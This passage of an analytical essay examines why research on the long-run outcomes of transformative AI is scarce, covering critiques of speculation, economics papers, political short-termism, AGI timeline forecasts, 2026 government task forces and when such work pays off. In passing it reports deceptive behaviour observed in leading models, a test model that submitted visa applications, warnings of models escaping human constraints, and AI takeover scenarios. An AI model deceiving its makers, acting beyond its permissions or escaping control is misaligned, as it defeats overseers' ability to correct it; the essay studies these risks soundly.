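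Nordmann would still want Omar to ask why anyone should accept the companies' promise, rather than what life will be like once they have kept it. So Omar might study a contract that a defence ministry is about to sign, and ask whether it lets the manufacturer change the robots' instructions after delivery. That thesis would be narrower and perhaps better, but it would not cover what a country should do if the robots were already in service.

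### What people mean by "speculative"

People who call long-run research speculative may mean that it lacks evidence, that it can't be proven wrong, or that it is associated with disreputable people or ideas. AI progress has affected these complaints very differently.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most exact account of the complaint about evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and further observation or research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of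 the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, would mostly reflect how unpredictable events are, and more observation wouldn't change it much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't consider nuclear war speculative. They regard a catastrophe caused by an AI that acts against its makers' intentions as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Under this definition, a risk being speculative is a reason to research it. If an asteroid had a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of damage and a mission to deflect it cost $1 billion, the mission would be worth launching without better information, because the expected damage would be $2 billion. A telescope that could first show whether the asteroid would do that damage would have a 98% chance of saving the cost of the mission, so it would be worth up to $980 million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund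 more research on AI risks, although they would like much more of it to be about how people actually use and misuse AI.

The definition also excludes many of this field's questions. Whether AI will concentrate power or help authoritarian governments depends on what people do, much as nuclear war does. Narayanan and Kapoor list both among the risks that matter more if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence, but by their own account these risks aren't speculative, and Omar could quote them on this in his grant application.

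Critics are harsher about probability estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards in the deck. There is neither a set of similar past cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Researchers have tried surveying experts instead, but experts interested in AGI are presumably more likely to answer. Fisher and Severini note that in one survey Bostrom relied on, 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run.

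The complaint about evidence has nevertheless lost much of its force where it concerns what AI systems can do. In 2007 a philosopher who worried that a machine might deceive its makers had nothing to examine. By 2025 researchers had observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, and testing for it had become a standard part of safety evaluations. They consider deception an engineering problem, but it is still one that can be studied by experiment. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they also warned that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, which would put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk.

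Such evidence is much less useful for studying lasting outcomes. A model that can break into a hospital's network shows that AI can be dangerous, but it has almost no bearing on who would command a robot army in 2060. The growth in evidence has therefore helped people who test models far more than it has helped Omar, which fits the pattern of hiring since 2020.

How much the lack of evidence should count also depends on the action proposed. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). They answer that a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, especially if those people wouldn't be the ones to cause them. That seems right for a law that bans a company from releasing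 a model. A grant that pays a political scientist for three years restricts nobody, so it should need much less justification. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting speculative risks aside as a category and then giving them low priority. That objection would be decisive against a ban on funding such research, but Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what governments do before the research is finished.

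The complaint that long-run research can't be proven wrong is now somewhat weaker for predictions about the next few years. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions, and later graded the predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the project's opponents have also made testable predictions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) listed expectations that both camps shared, including that existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028 and that AI systems would still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. By late 2026, models had already largely solved many of those benchmarks.

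A forecaster can recover from a missed prediction by moving the date, but readers can see that it has moved and by how much. At 65% of the original pace, for example, the scenario's takeoff to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Omar's claim about democracies without soldiers, however, has no date, and it may well be impossible to check within his lifetime.

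Criticism of this research for its disreputable associations has probably grown stronger. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. They suggest that a company can present itself as responsible by funding research on human extinction, with little effect on its current business, whereas research on manipulative chatbots might force it to change a product. They also object that if a 1% chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations outweighs anything that happens only to people now, no human right can ever take priority.

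None of this shows that a particular claim about the long run is false, and AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously. It even proposes one of its own, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with threats to its existence. It calls this path about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That may be right, but AlgorithmWatch offers no more data for it than Omar does for his robots, and concedes that its suspicion of a bias against such complicated paths would need empirical research.

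A reader who can't check a claim still has to judge it largely by who is making it, so being associated with people who lack credibility does the most damage where the evidence is thinnest. Progress in AI has made it harder to dismiss superintelligence as a pipe dream, as in Toner's remark, but easier to dismiss it as marketing, because forecasts of superintelligence now also help to sell shares.

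The visibility of AI companies may also hide how few researchers there are. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the superintelligence worldview as the one that dominates public discussion. That may be true, but only around a hundred people research long-run outcomes in the narrow sense. Chief executives and popular authors can fill much of the public discussion by themselves. An academic who hears about superintelligence every day could reasonably conclude that many people must be studying what would follow it.

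### How economists made the subject respectable

Economics is a useful test case because its journals are conservative, yet some have published work on very advanced AI. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites enough of this work to show how its language has changed. The guide is a reading list compiled by enthusiasts, not a count of papers, so it can show what economists have published but not how much work they failed to publish.

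Before 2023 the respectable subjects were automation, wages and inequality:

- In December 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose working papers economists read long before journals print the final versions, issued a paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on what AI would mean for incomes and unemployment.
- In 2018 the *American Economic Review* published Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's "The Race between Man and Machine", about how technology both displaces workers and creates new tasks for them.
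- The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published an article in 2018 that asked whether we should fear the robot revolution (its title added that the correct answer is yes), and another in 2022 on whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

In 2021, Tom Davidson wrote a long report on whether advanced AI could make economic growth explosive. Open Philanthropy published the report itself.

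The vocabulary has since become much more direct. In 2024 the NBER issued Korinek and Donghyun Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI", and *American Economic Review: Insights* published Charles Jones's "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk". In 2025 the NBER issued "A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2025) and Piotr Dworczak and Alex Smolin (2026) are among the theorists who have begun to write about whether to rely on an AI adviser that may be misaligned. Some recent work is less bold, such as a 2026 NBER working paper on how well American workers could adapt if AI displaced them. Narayanan also presented the opposing view, that of *AI as Normal Technology*, at a World Bank economics conference.

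The earliest of these papers came out about five years before ChatGPT, so AI progress can't explain how this began. A likelier explanation is that economists translated the subject into terms their colleagues already used. Fisher and Severini observe that most of these economists avoid phrases like "intelligence explosion" and write about productivity, growth, wages and inequality. Economists are also used to papers that consist mostly of a model. A referee who has no idea whether machines will replace all labour can still check what would happen to wages if they did. Such a paper also partly answers Nordmann, because the "if" remains a stated assumption, and a reader who rejects it knows which results to ignore.

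Questions about AI safety can also be put in terms that economists already use. To an economist, an AI system that may not do what its operator wants is a principal-agent problem, like a manager whose owner can't fully supervise them. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll proved that when an owner doesn't know what actions a manager could take, the contract with the best worst-case result for the owner is linear, meaning that it pays the manager a fixed share of the results. The proof assumes that the manager can't severely harm the owner. This assumption is acceptable for a shop manager but not for a very capable AI, so the UK AI Security Institute has invited economists to work out the best arrangement without it. Any theorist could check a proof of their answer, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

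Reputation must have helped. Stiglitz already had a Nobel prize in 2017, and a laureate doesn't have to worry about what a hiring committee will think of an odd topic. Acemoglu, who won the prize in 2024, has helped as a critic, because economists can hardly consider a subject beneath them while one of the most prominent among them is arguing about it. But his estimate of AI's economic effects covers no more than ten years, and he is sceptical of longer forecasts.

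Progress in AI is probably why "AGI" and "existential risk" later began to appear in titles. The timing fits, but a handful of titles is too little evidence to separate the effects of better AI, new funding and changing fashion.

Some questions about transformative AI are easier to put in economists' terms than others. The guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that work on existential catastrophe might be difficult to publish in microeconomics, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction is a corner solution, an extreme with nothing left to trade. Jones's title suggests he got round this by setting the risk against the growth that AI might bring. The guide also finds that much of the literature still treats AI as a labour economics topic, and that economists have rarely studied how concentration in the AI industry might turn into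 political power.

Omar could probably get a version of his thesis into an economics journal. He would model a ruler who has to pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal, let the price of replacing them with robots fall to zero, and derive what happens to everybody else's share of national income. The referees could check every line. But the model would treat the robots as belonging to the ruler, and part of Omar's original question was whether they would obey the ruler, the manufacturer or nobody.

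## Planning horizons in government, companies and funding

Much policy research starts because someone needs an answer by a certain date. The planning horizons Muehlhauser cites affect research mainly through this demand. An economics journal might publish Omar's model of a ruler who replaces soldiers with robots, but a defence ministry would still need a reason to ask for his advice.

Suppose a finance minister faces an election in three years and asks officials for measures that voters will notice before then. The officials commission studies of fuel duty and childcare costs from a think tank, which hires economists to write them. A student who wants to work at the think tank writes a thesis on fuel duty. The student may never have come across the question of how a state would fund itself once machines do most of the work, even though nobody involved decided that the question was unimportant.

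### How far ahead people plan

Tyler John and William MacAskill write in *The Long View* (2021) that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. Official estimates of what a law will cost typically cover a few years to a decade. In the same book, the astronomer Martin Rees writes that people today rarely plan more than a decade or two ahead, whereas medieval masons worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish. Rees thinks the masons could plan so far ahead because they expected their grandchildren to live much as they did. If so, expecting transformative AI could itself shorten people's horizons. Someone who thinks the world will be unrecognisable by 2035, for example, may see little point in designing a pension system for 2060.

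Researchers funded by philanthropists may still have to worry about next year's funding, even though their funders don't have to win elections. When Forethought announced itself in March 2025, it had about a year's funding. That could support work on several papers, but not a student's entire doctorate.

AI companies make large bets on the distant future, yet their safety commitments can have deadlines only weeks away. On 3 December 2026, American officials met Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by the end of December they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and that by the end of January they would have minimum internal controls in place. A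 researcher who wanted to be useful to these companies this winter would therefore study auditing.

Some of the short-sightedness in politics is reasonable. Benefits further in the future are less certain, so even a conscientious official would give them less weight. Other causes that John and MacAskill describe are harder to defend. People care more about themselves and those they know than about people who don't exist yet, and politicians want results they can take credit for before the next election. They also can't bind their successors. A government might start a fund today to share out the profits of automation in 2045, but a later government could spend the money on something else, so voters have little reason to accept higher taxes for it.

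### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on political short-termism comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American data on disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. This gives presidents an electoral reason to favor relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

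If voters don't reward preparation for floods, which happen every year, they seem even less likely to reward preparation for something that has never happened. This is only an analogy, and failing to prepare for AI may be worse in one respect, because a government that neglects its flood defences can still send relief, but a country that has lost control of its army may have no equivalent remedy.

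Voters may not be as short-sighted as this suggests. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief drawing on 2022 research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in preparedness than researchers had thought, and that legislators typically underestimate this. This could be consistent with the earlier finding if voters value preparedness but rarely notice when a president pays for it, since a levee that holds doesn't make the news. If legislators are wrong about what voters want, their mistake still explains why they neglect the future, but showing them better polling could correct it.

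John and MacAskill would rather change the institutions. They propose four reforms:

- Governments would set up independent research institutes to report on long-term trends and on the expected effects of policies.
- "Futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years, on a salary like a legislator's.
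- Legislators would have to publish a posterity impact statement for any law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years.
- In the long run, parliaments would gain an upper house for future generations. Its members' pensions would depend on how their decisions had turned out decades later.

The research institutes would do most for the neglected questions in AI governance, because they would create paying customers for the answers. The United States had an institute of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies. Congress abolished it even though 91% of congressional staff surveyed in 1990 had rated its reports useful or very useful. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels had helped to save about $60 billion.

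Stronger bodies have had shorter lives. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill infer that institutions with a veto or similar powers are too partisan to survive a change of government, so reformers should begin with gentler ones. The American office's 23 years give that advice some support. But every one of these bodies depended on politicians whose own horizons it was supposed to lengthen, and none of the proposals fully escapes that problem. (John and MacAskill themselves call the upper house speculative.)

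### Timelines in 2020 and 2026

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and so of whether it lies beyond a four-year horizon, have changed greatly since Muehlhauser wrote. *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's 2026 essay on planning under uncertainty, reproduces a graph of forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. The average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in a five-year window. Ord also recalls Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, so in 2020 even people with short timelines were mostly thinking at least two presidential terms ahead.

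Some forecasters now think transformative AI may arrive within the current term. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution to the research had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

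A panel of experts gave much later dates that spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it arrived by then, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave 2047.

It would be a mistake to set 2050 beside "before 2028" and conclude that the two groups are 22 years apart. They were forecasting different things:

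- **Ability.** Lifland and colleagues mean AI that surpasses the top experts. The panel's AGI has to outperform only a 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- **Availability.** The panel's AGI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. More than half of the panellists must also agree that it exists. A model that a company kept in its own laboratory would fail this test, but could presumably meet the AI Futures Project's definition.
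- **Assumptions.** Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The panel's median dates assume that AGI arrives this century.
- **Date of the forecast.** The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, about six months before the METR report.

The figures also differ in kind, since one is the chance of an event by a certain year and the other is a year. The panel's results allow a rough conversion. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 if it arrived this century, so the overall chance by then was about 20%. Spread evenly over the intervening years, that gives around 2% before 2028, compared with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%. Availability and timing may explain part of this gap, but the AI Futures Project is forecasting the more demanding level of ability, which should come later. The two groups must therefore disagree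 substantially about how fast AI is improving.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture of verbal and real disagreement across the field. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

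Many informed people fall between the two groups. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, argues that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts imply, and that the gap has been growing.

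Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. An official who ordered a two-year study based on their forecasts could have seen those forecasts change twice before the study was finished.

### What counts within four years

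Suppose a minister's adviser plans four years ahead and has time for one more topic. The choice is between transformative AI and a flood that has a 50% chance of happening in that period. The adviser scores each topic by multiplying the chance that the problem arrives within the four years by the harm it would do, and takes on the one with the higher score.

Take the Metaculus figure of 50 years as a 2020 forecast. If AGI was as likely as not to arrive within 50 years, and equally likely to arrive in any year if it hadn't already, then its chance of arriving within four years was 1 − 0.5^(4/50), or about 5%. The flood was ten times as likely, so AI would have come first only if it threatened more than ten times as much harm. The table repeats the calculation with forecasts from 2026:

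| Forecast | Chance within four years | How bad AI must be to match the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, around 2020 | 5% | 10 times as bad |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 6% | 8 times as bad |
| Ord, 2026 | 14% | 4 times as bad |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | at least 35–65% | at most 0.8 to 1.4 times as bad |

The figures for the expert panel and for Ord assume that the chance is spread evenly between the dates they gave, which may overstate it for the next few years. The AI Futures Project's figure covers only the period before 2028, so its chance for the full four years must be higher. As above, the forecasts are for different milestones.

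Whether shorter timelines have removed the barrier depends partly on which forecast the adviser believes. Almost nothing has changed since 2020 under the expert panel's forecast, but under the AI Futures Project's, the adviser should put AI at the top of the list even if it is no worse than the flood. Ord worries that ministers who hear about this uncertainty will pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

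Losing control of AI, or fighting a war over it, could easily do more than ten times as much harm as a flood. An adviser who accepted the 5% chance in the first row of the table and counted all of this harm should therefore have put AI first in 2020, but hardly any did. Many probably thought the chance was far below 5%, or that nothing they did would help. But an adviser who looks only four years ahead also leaves out any later harm, which is most of what is at stake.

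Suppose the flood does 1 unit of harm, while a badly handled arrival of AI does 5 units within the four years and 1,000 units over the following century. In 2020, an adviser who counts only the four years scores the flood at 0.5 and AI at 5% × 5, or 0.25, so the flood ranks higher. If the chance rises to 50%, AI scores 2.5 and ranks well above the flood.

A question that concerns only the later harm, such as who will own the wealth that machines produce in 2045, has no stakes within a minister's four-year horizon. It scores zero whether the chance of powerful AI arriving in that time is 5%, 50% or 100%. Shorter timelines can bring the arrival of powerful AI inside that horizon and still leave out most of what follows.

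### What governments began to study in 2026

In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name is misleading, because an executive order of 29 September had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in general. Still, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump wrote that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution. That is very close to Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, which it had struggled to get people to take literally.

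The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, which takes it to the middle of February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
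- "model control and accountability"

Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its vice chairs is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

All of this concerns the arrival of powerful AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds a few subjects, including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. Civil liberties could lead the task force to consider the world after powerful AI arrives, since surveillance powers that a government adopts in an emergency may outlast the emergency. But in four months the members are more likely to discuss what agencies may do with AI now.

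The government's plan for access to new models has an even shorter timetable. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. A month is enough time to find out whether a model helps people attack a power grid. Nobody has asked testers to study how ten years of such models would affect a democracy, and they couldn't learn much about that in a month.

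Congress has come closest to asking for research about the future. Its defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials by April 2026, and the committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. Lawfare describes the committee's job as forecasting how AI will develop, assessing what adversaries are doing, and planning for advanced systems such as AGI, which the act does not define.

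This committee would be a good official audience for Omar's work on robot armies, but it would probably be more interested in how soon China could field the robots than in whom they should obey. Another provision of the same act, Section 1533, sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028. The provision also ends the team by 2030, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary.

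Chinese statements in November 2026 had much the same focus. The country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. An essay that month from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Survival is a long-run outcome, but the warning is about surviving the arrival of such AI and doesn't address who should hold power afterwards.

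Governments have therefore done somewhat better than the disaster research would predict. Testing a model before release is a form of preparedness, and politicians have taken it up without a catastrophe forcing them to. One reason may be that AI had already caused incidents that an official could be asked about at a hearing. The visa applications could be tied to a date and a company, and an agency had to deal with them. The distribution of wealth in 2045 involves no incident that has already happened, so nobody will hold a hearing about it this year.

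### From too distant to too urgent

Shorter timelines may make it harder to study what happens after transformative AI arrives. A task force with 120 days has little use for a three-year project, and a doctoral student who starts now would finish around 2030, after many of the dates that forecasters give for transformative AI. Ord argues that slow work, such as writing a book or founding a research field, can still be extremely valuable because AI may take longer than people expect. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. A funder who was sure in 2016 that transformative AI was only three years away would have had little reason to support Dafoe.

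Another way to get the aftermath studied is to use the longer horizons that some officials already have. A ten-year budget estimate made in 2026 runs to 2036. If AI surpasses the top experts by the end of 2027, more than eight of those ten years come after that. How a state should fund itself as wages dwindle would then be part of a finance ministry's ordinary work, and a researcher could offer an answer in the form the ministry already uses.

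The ministry wouldn't have to believe the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners pick plausible, serious contingencies and work out a response to each, without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely a war is. They also say that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what difference a decision would make. So a budget office could add to its usual scenarios one in which income tax receipts fall by half between 2029 and 2036. It would need to hire somebody to work out what the government could tax instead.

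## Whether the problems can only be solved later

Muehlhauser's third reason for the scarcity of long-run research is that the issues may be intractable until a later time. Taken literally, this means that nobody can make progress yet. A weaker version, that an hour of work will achieve more later, is easier to believe and deters researchers almost as much, since someone who expects a question to get easier can always study something else first. For example, a budget office that plans for the loss of income tax could put off the detailed study until 2030. By then it would know which jobs machines had taken and who was collecting the profits, so a question that needs a year of work now might need only a month.

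### When an hour of work is worth most

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes one main reason to leave work until later and four to start early. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then discover that another part of AI mattered more, that policy mattered more than either, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't have known this at the start, but if she had waited, she could have learned it before choosing what to work on.

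The reasons to start early apply to particular kinds of work:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and turning it round. The sooner that happens, the less effort people waste.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains that cost little to keep up, such as a degree or political influence. A degree is worth more at 22 than at 50 because there are more years left in which to use it.
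- Growth is labour that produces more labour later, by earning money to invest or by recruiting people.
- Serial depth matters when work has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, close to the time, and that work on growth or direction in 2014 was worth ten times as much as that later research. If both guesses were right, an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 was worth more than a hundred times an hour of specific research that year. A philosopher who accepted them should have spent the year recruiting other philosophers and left writing a book on digital minds until the 2030s. Ord did allow for some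 early research, for example to find out whether a risk was credible or to make the subject respectable enough for universities to take up, but he valued it mainly for its effects on growth and direction.

His guesses assumed plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for even odds of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Many forecasters now expect far less. To see how much this matters, suppose that growth multiplies labour tenfold over 30 years, which is about 8% a year, and that nearsightedness fades at the same steady rate:

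| Years left | Hour of direct research now | Hour of growth now | Growth compared with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times as valuable |
| 15 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 1.6 times |

Most people should still recruit rather than do research if there are fifteen years left. If there are three, the difference is small enough that people should usually choose based on their own talents, so a good researcher who is a poor recruiter should do the research.

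The steady rate is a simplification, and it could be wrong in either direction. A doctorate takes longer than three years, so training researchers through doctorates adds nothing in the last row. But if a mentor spends 200 hours on a trainee who then works full-time for two and a half years, the field gains more than 4,000 hours, provided the trainee wouldn't have joined anyway. Nearsightedness also depends more on how much the world will change than on the number of years. If the next three years bring as much change as Ord expected in thirty, a researcher in 2026 may be no better able to foresee the aftermath of transformative AI than one in 2014 was. Waiting for a clearer view would then leave only a few months for the research.

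The time needed for steps that must be done in order matters more when less time is left. Suppose a treaty needs two years of legal research and then two years of negotiation. With fifteen years left, the research could start as late as 2037, but with three years left, the treaty would be a year late even if the research started now.

### Working on the case where AI comes soon

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this uncertainty is a reason to work on the scenarios where it arrives early. Only people already working on the problem can help if AI arrives soon, whereas many others will have decades to prepare if it arrives in 2060.

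His model compares safety work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with safety work for AI that comes "later", in the 50 years after that. He assumes that nobody knows how hard either problem is. Solving it might take one person ten years or ten thousand, so each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. An extra year of work therefore helps ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

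The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is then the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to guess each of them, and took the medians:

- The soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, because people can see the near future better.
- The later case would eventually receive 10 times as much work in total.

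Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra hour on the soon case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

A second model looks only at growth. It assumes that work on each problem keeps attracting more work until somebody needs the answer, so the value of an extra hour depends on the percentage it adds to the work done so far. The median guess was that the later case had already received 3 times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and wouldn't take either at face value. His colleagues' guesses for the ratio of total work also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30, which would put the first model's answer anywhere from 0.5 to 10.

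The guesses about timing are the most out of date. For someone who now considers the two periods equally likely, the first ratio rises from 0.22 to 1, and the models give 15 and 3. Both then favour the soon case, though the other ratios must have changed too, since far more people work on near-term safety than in 2015. The reasoning also applies outside technical safety. If a state is going to lose its tax base in 2031, few people could have a plan ready, whereas many people who are still at school could write a plan for 2070.

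Cotton-Barratt also suggests that people neglect this work because they hate to look silly, a reason that isn't among Muehlhauser's four. Anyone who prepares for an unlikely early arrival will probably turn out to have prepared for nothing, and by then the chance will seem to have been about zero all along. This makes it hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing.

### Leaving everything but alignment to superintelligence

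The case for waiting is stronger if AI systems will do the later research. The argument is that the only problem that needs work now is alignment, which means making AI systems do what their makers intend. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and today's work on problems such as tax policy won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it for a tax plan, and it will write a better one than any economist could.

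An early form of this idea appears in the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on that chapter, Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information available earlier. He thinks that for many questions in mathematics and philosophy it hardly matters when the answer comes, and that later people or machines will be better equipped to find it, so he would leave those questions and work on urgent ones, including AI safety. Some people now go further and would leave most of the safety work to AI too. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that they are simply short of ideas, though it says their reasoning has some logic.

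If the argument is right, hardly anyone should be studying long-run outcomes today. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they agree that some work can wait. For instance, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But they list several conditions under which waiting is a mistake.

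The simplest reason not to leave a problem for later AI to solve is that the problem may arrive first. For example, a group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A superintelligence built afterwards might be able to work out how to restore democracy, but it would belong to the people who had abolished democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of such a seizure to arise before the danger of a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover by AI would be easier with help from willing humans who already had some power.

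Precedents are another reason to start early. Countries will probably make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. If the next one lasts half as long, it could still be in force when companies begin to mine asteroids with robots, and it may determine who is allowed to mine them.

Another problem is time lags, which superintelligence can't always shorten. Political terms last for years, so the leader in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected well before then. For example, advice from a superintelligence in 2031 would come too late to affect the 2028 American presidential election.

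### A deal that works only in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse's next condition is the veil of ignorance, a term from political philosophy for choosing rules before you know what position you will hold under them. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it.

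This isn't obvious, because the expected share is 20% either way. The guarantee is better only if the first slice of wealth and security matters more to a country than the last. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. Here is how the deal looks to a country with a 20% chance of winning and to its rival with an 80% chance:

| | Shares under the deal | Races for everything |
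|---|---|---|
| Weaker country | √0.2 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Stronger country | √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |

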